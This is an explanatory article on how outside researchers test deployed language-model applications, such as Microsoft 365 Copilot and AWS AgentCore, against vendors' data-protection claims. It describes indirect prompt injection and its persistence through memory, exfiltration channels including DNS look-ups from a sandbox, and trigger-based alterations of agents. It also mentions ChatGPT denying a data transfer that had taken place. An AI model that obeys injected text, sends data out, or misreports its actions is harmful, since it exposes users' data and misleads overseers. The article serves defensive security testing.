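# Testing deployed language-model applications against vendors' security and data-exposure claims

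## How language-model applications handle data and how it can leak

A large language model generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. By itself, it has no access to anyone's files. Companies build it into deployed applications, which are products in use that connect the model to instructions, data sources, tools and an interface. Examples include office assistants, coding agents and the chatbot on a bank's website. Many of these applications can read e-mail, contracts or customer records.

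Vendors make claims about what happens to that data, and outside security researchers test those claims. They may appear in documentation, a privacy policy, a settings page or a safety report. Typical claims are that an assistant shows employees only the documents they could already open, or that it blocks malicious instructions hidden in incoming mail. Outside testers rarely have the vendor's code, so they start by tracing how a request travels through the product and look for places where data could reach the wrong person.

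### The path of a request

Microsoft has published an outline of how its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, handles a request, and other enterprise assistants work similarly. Suppose an employee wants to know what the company agreed with a supplier about delivery dates.

1. The employee, signed in to a work account, types the question into Copilot in a program such as Word.
2. Copilot looks for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It searches the company's e-mails, chats, documents and meetings through a service named Microsoft Graph. It can also search the web and any outside services that the company has connected.
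3. Copilot assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response: the vendor's instructions, the employee's question, the retrieved passages and any attached files. Assistants with a memory add stored notes.
4. The model generates a response. In an agent, an application that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, the output may be a tool call, such as an instruction to open a web page or send a message. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and the model continues.
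5. Copilot processes the response. It may query Microsoft Graph again, and it runs content classifiers along with security, compliance and privacy checks.
6. Word displays the answer, and Copilot stores the exchange in the employee's chat history.

According to Copilot's transparency note, Microsoft limits what Copilot retrieves to data that the individual user can already access, and it designed the search index to respect the same limits. These limits depend on who may read a document, regardless of who wrote it. Copilot can therefore retrieve a stranger's e-mail from an employee's inbox, because the employee is allowed to read it.

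Outside text therefore enters at the second and third steps, through mail, shared files and web results. Microsoft's help page on Copilot's sources also lists the links and images that users attach, and describes a switch that turns off access to work data. In an agent, more outside text can arrive with every tool result. Data can leave the company at the display step if an answer contains an image that the program loads from another server, because the request for that image can carry data with it.

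### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads for somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example of indirect injection. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who never uses the recruiter's software hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve the application.

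Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its vendor forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as merely a source of embarrassing output. In indirect injection, the user is the victim and may lose their own files.

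Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists for language models. Both writers attribute prompt injection to the fact that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data, and David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection completely.

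Vendors try to separate the parts of a model's context by labelling them (system instructions, user message, tool output) and training the model to give each label a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise these labels from the internal activity of open models. They used identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled a whole conversation about gardening as user text. Because the style of the text outweighed its label, the classifiers still identified the passages of model reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct labels.

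This confusion also predicted successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also rewrote one kind of attack text in a neutral style while keeping its argument, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. That drop is hard to explain unless the style itself caused much of the attacks' success.

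### Retrieved files and stored memory

In context manipulation, an attacker changes an assistant's behaviour by altering the material around the user's question rather than the question itself. Retrieved files are the obvious route, since anyone who can email an employee or edit a shared document can write text that may enter the context. The effect normally lasts as long as that text stays in the context.

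Stored memory can make a prompt injection last beyond a single session. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built a mock chat application with a simple memory and exposed it to injected instructions, which led the model to save part of the attack as a note. The application behaved normally after a reset, but when the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, the instructions came back into the context and took effect again.

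An attacker may not need the model to write false information to an agent's memory. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe a forged request, sent from a victim's signed-in browser, that plants it there directly. They constructed this scenario by analogy with known web attacks and did not report it from a commercial product. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a case from actual use involving Haiou, a software bundle for jailbreaking OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The security firm Check Point found that Haiou permanently altered the agent's trusted instructions so that it advertised a third-party service. Advertising is a mild result, but the change was written in ordinary language, so there was no conventional malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

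### Willison's three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction can steal data only if the application gives it something to steal and a way to send it. Willison lists three conditions that together make theft possible:

- the application has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- it has an outbound channel, which is any route by which it can send data outside.

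Exfiltration is the movement of data to a party who should not have it. It can happen through outbound channels that are easy to overlook, including tools that send e-mail, images loaded from a web address, and links that the user clicks. Willison (2025) noted in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions for such a leak: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and an outbound channel.

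Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft, and vendors usually block the outbound channel. Willison's 2025 list has 17 cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab products in the weeks before publication. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking that channel. This doesn't prevent the injection itself, so an attacker who can no longer collect the data may still be able to make the assistant summarise a document falsely or misuse a tool that changes records.

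The conditions also explain why a product that is safe on its own can become unsafe when combined with others. Users increasingly connect tools from several vendors to one assistant, and one tool may supply the private data while another supplies the untrusted content. No single vendor controls the combination. David C advises limiting the damage in advance by lowering the application's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more privileges than the stranger. This rule is hard to follow because much of what people want from an assistant is for it to read and act on such email.

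### Leaks that need no injection

Data can leak in many ways without any attacker's text in the context. The simplest is a failure of access rules, which is sometimes the customer's mistake. Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that Copilot surfaces only organisational data that the user has at least permission to view, and it tells customers to make sure those permissions are right. If someone has mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, Copilot can show it to any employee who asks about salaries, and Microsoft's claim will still be true.

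In other cases the application is at fault. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe applications in which the model writes a request for a record and the service behind it returns the record without checking whether the user is allowed to have it. Search systems can also leak data through embeddings, the lists of numbers they convert text into to compare meanings. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that someone who intercepts embeddings can reconstruct personal data from them.

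Data can also leak through shared infrastructure. Many applications send their requests to outside companies that run models for large numbers of customers, so an intruder at one host can read the traffic of all its customers. The industrial security company Dragos tested for this with canary data, which are invented, recognisable records planted so that their appearance in the wrong place proves a leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos put unique canary data into about two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the prompts went out between July and November 2026 and contained unique links and working credentials for empty accounts. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew of an intruder until Dragos told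 them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the stolen credentials within hours.

Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too. This is an inference, though a strong one. The lack of alerts from the remaining bait credentials is much weaker evidence that nobody copied the prompts containing them, because a canary can't detect someone who copies a prompt without using its credentials.

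The same experiment detected undisclosed sharing with third parties. Constantin reports that resellers and a Chinese AI laboratory also used the bait, often when the request had a zero-data-retention setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from keeping prompts. In *Dragos*, an article for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) reports that intermediaries read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have seen them. OpenRouter, which distributes customers' requests among model providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention status of 125 endpoints (the addresses that receive requests), some of them as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

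A model can also reproduce passages memorised from its training data, which is a leak from before the user ever opened the application.

### The 2023 experiments and what has changed

Researchers began seriously studying these problems in real products in 2023. Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on mock applications, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. In one Bing test, the injected text instructed the model to obtain the user's real name, and the model kept asking for it in later turns. Bing's filters blocked some instructions when a user typed them but missed the same instructions in a retrieved page. The code-completion attack was much less reliable, especially inside larger programs. These qualitative experiments showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

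Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tested 36 commercial applications and succeeded against 31. Ten vendors confirmed the findings. An application counted as vulnerable if at least one of five attack scenarios worked, and the scenarios included getting it to write unrelated code or append a phrase to its answer. The researchers obtained the hidden instructions of 13 applications. The attacker was always the user, so the test covered only direct injection, and the 31 out of 36 figure does not estimate how many applications would have exposed another customer's records.

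The models tested in both papers are long out of date, and newer ones resist the simpler attacks. In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. An attack adapted to the weakness they had identified succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts. Those were OpenAI models from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current products. The gap between the standard and adapted attacks is the more durable finding, since a real attacker can also adapt.

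Applications have changed at least as much as models. Bing Chat could search and read a page. Microsoft's transparency note now also covers agents that carry out tasks on their own and one that operates a browser or desktop, which Microsoft warns can increase security and privacy risks. Attacks have continued as well. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on 5 December, describes three related methods, together named ReLeak, for stealing data through Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

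### Testing a model and testing an application

Testing a model involves sending it prompts and scoring the responses, while testing an application involves running the whole product, including its retrieval, permissions, filters, tools and display. The two can give quite different results. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tried the injection techniques then known on ten applications and had only partial success on two. The surrounding software had protected models that might well have complied if tested alone. Some products treated the user's text as material to analyse, and some imposed strict formats or time limits that disrupted the attack.

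Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a deliberately insecure ticketing application and ran five attack scenarios against it with seven models. Susceptibility varied widely between models, even though the application's flaw was always present. A cautious model can hide such a flaw until the vendor switches to another model. For this reason, Singh and colleagues argue against analysing weaknesses only at the level of the model.

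The relevant way to test a vendor's claim about a product is to test the product itself, but an outsider sees only the result. When an attack fails, the tester usually cannot tell whether the model ignored the instruction, a filter removed it, or the display stopped the data from getting out. A change to any one of these could later make the same attack work.

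## Turning a vendor's statement into a test

An outsider can test a vendor's claim only if some observable result would show it to be false. This is fairly easy with conventional software, because the tester knows which output each input should produce. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, explains that this method suits language models badly because there is no single expected answer. A model may correctly summarise the same meeting in three bullet points or in two paragraphs. NVISO recommends defining limits on the product's behaviour and testing whether it stays within them.

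Its example is a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its hidden instructions. The developers tested the rule, including against known attacks, and found no problems. Two days after launch, a user obtained the instructions with a variation on those attacks that the tests didn't include. The tests were too narrow, but the rule was a good one to test because anyone could see when the chatbot had broken it. Many vendor statements must be clarified before violations are that easy to recognize.

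### The parts of a testable claim

In its 2024 privacy documentation, Microsoft wrote that Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". To turn this into a hypothesis, a tester has to settle five things, preferably before the test, because someone who decides afterwards what counts as a leak can make almost any result fit.

| Part | What the tester decides | In a test of Microsoft's statement |
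|---|---|---|
| Asset | Which data the claim protects | An invented supplier contract in the company's document store |
| Actor | Who should not get it | Ben, an employee without permission to view the contract |
| Boundary | Which line the data should not cross | The contract's access list |
| Configuration | Which version and settings the claim covers | Copilot with its default settings, on a recorded date |
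| Refuting observation | What would show the claim to be false | A detail found only in the contract appears in an answer to Ben |

Suppose Ben's colleague Ana does have permission, and both ask Copilot what price the supplier agreed to. If Microsoft's statement is true, Ana may get the price, but Ben never will, however he words the question. The word "only" makes this a strong claim, and one confirmed leak to Ben would refute it for that configuration.

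A claim to reduce attacks needs a different test. Microsoft writes on its AI security page that it uses classifiers to "detect and reduce instances" of indirect prompt injection. One successful injection wouldn't refute that claim. A tester would have to show that attacks succeed just as often with the classifiers as without them, but outsiders usually can't switch off a vendor's classifiers.

Small differences in wording can also change what a test shows. Microsoft states on a more recent security page that Copilot "only accesses data that users are authorized to access". If Copilot's search retrieved the contract for Ben but the model left it out of the answer, Copilot would have accessed the contract without surfacing it. The 2024 sentence would then be true and the newer one false, but Ben's screen would look the same as if the search had never retrieved the contract.

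*AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange at the software-security foundation OWASP, treats retrieving a document the user isn't allowed to see as a failure even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already crossed the boundary. It advises querying the search index directly with different users' credentials, without the model. Vendors and companies that built their own assistants can do this. Someone with only a chat window can refute the vendor's claim about access if a forbidden document shows up in an answer, but can't confirm the claim if none does.

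Microsoft still claims that Copilot surfaces only organisational data the user can already access. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that the company kept this rule when it updated its guidance on 18 August 2026.

### What the permission statement leaves open

The statement stays true even if the company's own permissions are wrong, as with the mistakenly shared salary spreadsheet. It also stays true if an attacker steals data through a user who has permission to see it. An injected instruction that takes effect in Ana's session works with Ana's access. Microsoft presents this as a safeguard, since the attacker can reach only what the user can reach. This limits the damage, but a finance director may have access to most of what an attacker wants. A tester who stole Ana's contract this way would have found a serious flaw without refuting the permission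 statement.

Permission to view a document also doesn't determine where its contents may go next. Microsoft's 2024 documentation listed two ways data might leave the Microsoft 365 service: plugins, which connect Copilot to other services, and web searches. When web search is on, Copilot writes a short query based on the user's prompt, and sometimes on company data, and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

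In Microsoft's example, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its public finances. Copilot sends two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The sentence about the acquisition isn't sent, and Microsoft removes the link between the queries and the identities of the user and the customer. Fabrikam's name still leaves the service, and in a secret takeover the name may be the sensitive part. The usual data protection agreement with customers didn't apply to these searches, according to the same documentation. According to another page, on Copilot Chat, Bing has different data-handling practices and Microsoft acts as an independent data controller for it, with its own legal responsibility for how it uses the data.

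Agents and connectors add destinations for data. Microsoft tells developers that an agent connected to Copilot can use queries based on the user's prompts, conversation history and Microsoft 365 data. Connectors can also let another company's assistant fetch files from Microsoft. Microsoft explains in its guide to these connectors that it checks authorisation when the request arrives, but that data "can still egress" to the other service. Some connectors copy files into the other vendor's index, where Microsoft's access check no longer applies.

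Each of these routes needs its own hypothesis. For example, a tester might check whether any text from Ana's contract reaches Bing apart from a few search terms. Copilot helps by displaying the queries it generates, but that display is the product's own report of what it sent. The evidence can be better for agents, because testers can connect their own agent and record exactly what it receives.

### Wording that no test can refute

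Software vendors often advertise "enterprise-grade security", but the phrase does not specify any data, attacker or boundary, and "enterprise-grade" has no agreed meaning. Even a demonstrated leak would not disprove the claim, because the vendor could reply that large companies suffer leaks too.

Longer statements can be nearly as empty. In a post for customers, Microsoft writes that "Your organizational data stays protected within your Microsoft 365 environment." This names an asset and something like a boundary. But a tester who saw a company's project name go out in a Bing query wouldn't know whether the claim had failed, because Microsoft's documentation describes such queries and the data might still count as "protected". A training page says Microsoft designed Copilot "to protect your data at both the tenant and the environment level", where a tenant is one customer's separate area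 of the service. A leak wouldn't contradict that statement, because it describes only what the designers intended.

Hedged verbs have the same effect. Microsoft's 2024 documentation states that a customer's permission settings "can help ensure" that data won't unintentionally leak between users, groups and tenants. Even ten leaks would be consistent with that statement. A tester does better to look for the vendor's most specific published statement on the subject, or to ask the vendor which result it would accept as a failure.

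OWASP's AI Testing Guide helps split a vendor's broad promise into specific tests. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and describes four layers of tests, for the application, model, data and infrastructure. The guide's 32 tests include separate entries for sensitive data leaks, leakage of users' input, disclosure of hidden instructions, exfiltration while the product is running, and violations of plugin boundaries. A vendor that promises to keep data safe has implicitly promised good results on all five, and a product could pass four and fail the fifth. OWASP still calls the guide an incubator project, so it carries less authority than an established standard.

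### Canary data and control conditions

The contract in Ana and Ben's test should be canary data, with details that exist nowhere else. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), written for fields such as healthcare and clinical research, recommends planting fictitious names, addresses and record numbers in realistic formats among the documents an assistant can search. The tester then asks for them directly and indirectly, through requests for summaries or lists, and a program checks the answers for the planted values. The framework is a proposal with an illustrative case, so it doesn't measure how many real leaks such checks catch.

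Good canaries survive rewording. Copilot may paraphrase a distinctive sentence beyond recognition, but it will probably repeat an invented supplier's name or an odd price such as €48,317. If every document has its own canary, the tester can also tell which document a leak came from.

Canaries also make scoring simple, because a tester can search the responses for an exact value such as "€48,317". Where a leak has no fixed form, testers often use a second language model as a judge, and then have to test the judge. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) compared such a judge with two security professionals on 91 responses. The judge and the professionals agreed in 94.5% of cases, and none of the disagreements was between a clear success and a clear failure.

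If Ben asks about the contract and gets nothing, there are several possible explanations. Copilot may have respected the access list, or it may not have indexed the contract yet, or the question may have been too vague to find it. Control conditions separate these:

- Ana asks the same question. If Copilot can't find the price for Ana either, Ben's clean result is worthless.
- Ben tries to open the contract in the ordinary way. If it opens, the tester has set the permissions wrongly, and an answer from Copilot wouldn't be a leak.
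- Ben asks about a contract that doesn't exist. This shows how readily Copilot invents prices, so that the tester doesn't mistake a lucky guess for a disclosure.

OWASP AI Exchange similarly advises people testing agents to confirm that each safeguard works under normal conditions before attacking it, because otherwise they can't tell a safeguard that failed under attack from one that never worked.

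To test how quickly a permission change takes effect, the tester also removes Ana's permission and has Ana repeat the question. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that a restricted or deleted document also disappears from the search index and any temporary copies. Microsoft's sentence does not allow for a delay, although a vendor would probably defend one of a few minutes. A tester who intends to count a delay as a failure should decide in advance how long a delay to allow.

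### Observation from outside the product

For the permission test, Ben's screen is the right place to look, but testing a claim about an outbound channel requires looking at the receiving end. If a vendor says that its assistant cannot send data to an unknown server, the tester sets up a server and checks whether anything arrives. OWASP AI Exchange notes that looking for an attack's effects downstream usually works better than scanning the model's answers. An assistant can send an e-mail and then produce a harmless summary, so the tester has to check the mailbox to find out what happened.

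The Dragos experiment followed this principle by waiting for someone to use its planted links and credentials. An audit of 17 model providers instead used a statistical test on response times to look for signs of other customers' prompts. In each case the evidence covers only the place under observation, just as an empty mailbox doesn't rule out an outgoing web request.

An assistant's account of its own actions is unreliable evidence. If a tester asks Copilot whether it opened the contract, which tools it used or whether it sent anything out, the answer comes from the same text prediction as any other answer, and the model may have no access to the logs that would settle the matter. In a test of network isolation described in the next section, ChatGPT denied a data transfer that had taken place. A model can also generate a plausible account of a breach that never happened when a tester presses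 it for one.

A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, has the same weakness. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* describes this text as model output and "not guaranteed internal computation". It still recommends recording the text and comparing it with the tool calls that follow, since a mismatch may reveal deception. The same approach is sensible for any self-report. If a model mentions a tool or a file, the tester can look for it in the logs. The useful entries show which tool ran, with what inputs, under whose identity and whether a person approved it.

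Customers can get some of this for Copilot. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company stores each prompt and response with citations to the material behind the answer, and administrators can search these records. If the record of Ben's session cited the contract, that would be much stronger evidence than Copilot's explanation. The records still come from the vendor, so a missing citation is weaker evidence than a present one.

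### Repeated trials and changing products

A single attempt reveals little about a product whose answers vary. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to run each attack several times and report a rate instead of a single pass or fail, using the same model version, tools, permissions and settings as the live product. It also calls for separate tests of single messages and long conversations, because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth. Testers should also list what they didn't test. Some developers turn off the randomness in the model's output to avoid varying answers. NVISO says this makes runs easier to compare, but that someone can still manipulate a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

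Test results also go out of date, so Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of important test cases whenever the model, the instructions, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. The tester checks whether the application now breaks a limit it used to keep, for example by revealing a planted identifier that used to stay hidden. The wording of the answers can differ between runs. The records should include the prompts, the outputs and the model version for later investigation.

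An outside tester often cannot tell that a system has changed. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered agents built on open models one component at a time, such as the instructions, the document search or the model itself, while trying to keep the answers to the test questions intact. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' answers, and GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model used as a judge, accepted 94.1%. GPT-5-nano missed more of the changes because it was better at recognising correct answers, which the altered systems mostly gave.

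One alteration took effect only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. The altered system made exactly the same decisions as the original on the ordinary questions, but 81% of its answers to 58 questions containing the trigger were harmful. The researchers designed their changes to escape notice, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary update goes undetected.

They also proved a limit on how well testing can tell the two systems apart. Let ε be the average difference between the systems' distributions of answers over the test questions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For any detection method that uses N independent answers, the probability of flagging the altered system exceeds the probability of flagging the original by at most Nε. That gap is at most one percentage point after 100 trials if ε is 0.0001, and zero after any number of trials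 if ε is zero.

Su and colleagues propose publishing a digital fingerprint of every component, so that a tester can detect a change without querying the system. This works only for components that have been fingerprinted. When they changed a randomness setting that had no fingerprint, a third of the outputs changed but the published fingerprints still matched. Vendors of commercial assistants don't normally give outsiders such fingerprints. In practice, testers can instead record the date, the licence, the region, every visible setting and whatever version name the product displays, and report the result as applying to those conditions.

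### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to get the contract through Ben's account and sees no leak. Let p be the probability of a leak in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate after n clean trials is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 clean trials, the bound is 2.95%. If the true leak rate were higher, 100 trials would produce at least one leak more than 95% of the time.

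An attacker can try more than once, so a 3% leak rate is a greater risk than it may sound. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for leak rates at the upper bound.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of a leak in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
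| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

These are the worst cases consistent with the data, and the true rate may be zero. Still, ruling out a leak rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak, far more than most people will run by hand.

The formula holds only if the tester notices every leak. If the check catches only half of them, the bound doubles, and 100 clean trials are consistent with a leak rate of up to about 6%. The trials must also be independent and have the same leak probability. If a tester asks ten questions ten times each and the outcome depends mostly on the question, the 100 trials show little more than ten would, and the bound is nearer 26%. Attempts may also influence each other if they share a conversation or an account with stored memory.

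Repetition may be the wrong way to test the permission statement. Access checks are usually ordinary software, which NVISO says testers can still examine in the traditional way. If the check works for Ana's contract, asking Ben's question 1,000 times will mostly repeat the same working check. The tester would learn more by varying the documents, sharing links and group memberships.

The most serious problem is that an attacker adapts. The bound applies to attempts like the tester's own, but an attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. The trials are then no longer independent, and p is no longer fixed. The gap between standard and adapted attacks in Ye and colleagues' agent experiment shows how much this can matter.

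Jannawar found a similar gap using 279 attack prompts and three test systems. Hardened systems resisted all the prompts, but a program that revised its attempts based on the answers then broke through on every system within three to five rounds. A system that resists a fixed list of attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. Jannawar built the targets for the study, so the result doesn't show how quickly a commercial assistant would fail.

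For these reasons, OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and not to dismiss a rare result if the harm would be severe. The arithmetic still helps testers judge how little a short series of tests without a failure establishes, but even a long series is not a guarantee.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

Vendors asked for evidence of security often provide a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures that protect its systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an outside body found that the company's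 management system met the standard within a stated scope.

Both documents can be good evidence that a company reviews its employees' access, keeps logs and responds to incidents. A customer could hardly check these things from a chat window. But an auditor can issue either document without testing whether Ben can get Ana's contract by asking Copilot for it.

Jannawar argues that the gap is fundamental, because these frameworks assume that attackers get in through faulty logins or badly configured storage, whereas an attack on a language model can consist of a well-chosen sentence. Jannawar also notes that neither framework has a specific control for prompt injection. That is a fair description of the standard requirements, but companies can add their own controls, which a SOC 2 auditor can then examine. The customer has to check which products, controls and dates the report covers. Microsoft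 also lists Copilot under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, which likewise certifies a management system.

A security assessment of the product itself is more relevant to the permission statement than a certificate for the whole company. Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine Copilot implementations for conventional flaws and for OWASP's ten main risks of language-model applications. Microsoft says it resolved the findings promptly, and it offers the report for download. However, Microsoft chose and paid the tester, and the result applies to the versions that Casaba examined.

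### Permission to test

The test with Ana and Ben is fairly safe because the tester can own both accounts, the tenant and the invented contract. A leak would then expose nobody's real data. The same test on an employer's live system requires the employer's consent, which doesn't cover Microsoft's shared infrastructure or another company's plugin. A tester who finds a stranger's data should stop, keep only what the report requires and tell the vendor.

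Many vendors run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The rules usually specify which products a tester may examine, which methods are off limits and when the tester may publish. Microsoft directs people who find flaws in Copilot to its AI Bounty Program, and asks them to follow the disclosure practices of whichever company owns the platform. Terms of service can be stricter, and may ban something a test requires, such as bypassing safeguards or sending automated queries. A vendor can close the account of a tester who breaks these terms. Testers therefore need to read both the programme rules and the terms of service, and get written permission where the two conflict.

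The law partly protects researchers who test these applications. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring cases over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and a study of biased or harmful answers may not count as security research. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies fill this gap by committing not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules and not to suspend their accounts.

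In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne published a standard commitment for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary. A company can authorise testing only of its own systems, so a test that runs through several vendors' products may need permission from more than one of them.

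## Claims of network isolation: AWS Bedrock AgentCore and ChatGPT

When someone uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and asks for the average order value, many products have the model write and run a short program to calculate it exactly, rather than produce a plausible number from the text alone. The component that runs the program is called a code interpreter. Nobody reviews the program before it runs, and a prompt injection hidden in the spreadsheet may have influenced it, so vendors run it in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment with limited access to anything outside it.

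Vendors make two claims about sandboxes. One is that a program can't break into the machine it runs on or into another customer's sandbox. The other, network isolation, is that the program can't exchange data with the outside. A product can meet one claim but not the other. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found a network leak in Amazon's code interpreter but praised the product for running code in small virtual machines, a stronger barrier than some competitors provide.

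Network isolation is supposed to remove the outbound channel, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. If it works, even code written entirely by an attacker cannot send out the data it reads.

### Why one signal is enough

A claim of "no external access" rules out every signal to the outside, so a single confirmed signal refutes it for that configuration. The tester can own both the account that runs the sandbox and the server that listens for the signal, so the test needs no real customer's data. The model's unpredictability hardly matters, because the product is designed to run code and the tester can supply that code without having to persuade a model to write it.

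A signal that reaches the tester's server might still have come from the tester's own laptop, or from a virus scanner that opened a link. Both are unlikely if the signal carries a marker that exists only in the code inside the sandbox. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent an invented secret out of Amazon's sandbox, saw it arrive in its own server's log, and checked that the request came from an Amazon address.

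Seeing no traffic leave the sandbox is much weaker evidence, because the test covers only the routes the tester tried, and an outsider never knows whether there are others.

### AgentCore and the first report

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells AgentCore to companies that build and run their own AI agents. Its code interpreter has three network settings. Public mode has full internet access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer sets up and controls. Sandbox mode needs almost no setup, and AWS originally wrote that it provided "complete isolation with no external access".

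On 1 September 2025, BeyondTrust reported to AWS that name look-ups still left the sandbox. A name look-up finds the numeric address behind a name such as example.com. The request can pass through several servers to one run by the name's owner, so it can carry a little information to that owner even if no connection follows.

BeyondTrust discovered the leak by running a command in the sandbox that tried to contact a server the company was monitoring. The attempt seemed to fail with an error message, but the server had already recorded the look-up. Anyone who relied on the error message would have concluded that the isolation worked.

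AWS reproduced the finding on 4 September, but its security team asked for a fuller demonstration with data moving in both directions. BeyondTrust delivered one on 20 October, and AWS reproduced that too. An instruction hidden in a data file led the agent to write code that opened the channel. BeyondTrust could then run commands in the sandbox from outside and read whole files from the account's storage, which it had filled with invented customer records, access keys and revenue figures.

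*AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports that AWS released AgentCore to all customers on 13 October, six weeks after it learned of the leak.

How much an attacker could steal depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust found that these could easily be too broad. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every file in the account's main storage service and had full access to the account's stored passwords and keys. An attacker would also need to get code into the sandbox, for example through prompt injection or a compromised software package, such as one of the more than 270 third-party packages that come with the interpreter.

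### A new sentence in place of a fix

AWS deployed a fix on 1 November 2025. On 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it said it would not fix the leak and would instead change its description of sandbox mode.

A week later AWS gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop and scored the report 7.5 on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The initial score was 8.1, and BeyondTrust's timeline doesn't include a reason for the reduction. Both scores fall in the "high" band, so the change made little practical difference.

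BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, after more than six months of coordinated disclosure. In this practice, researchers report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish.

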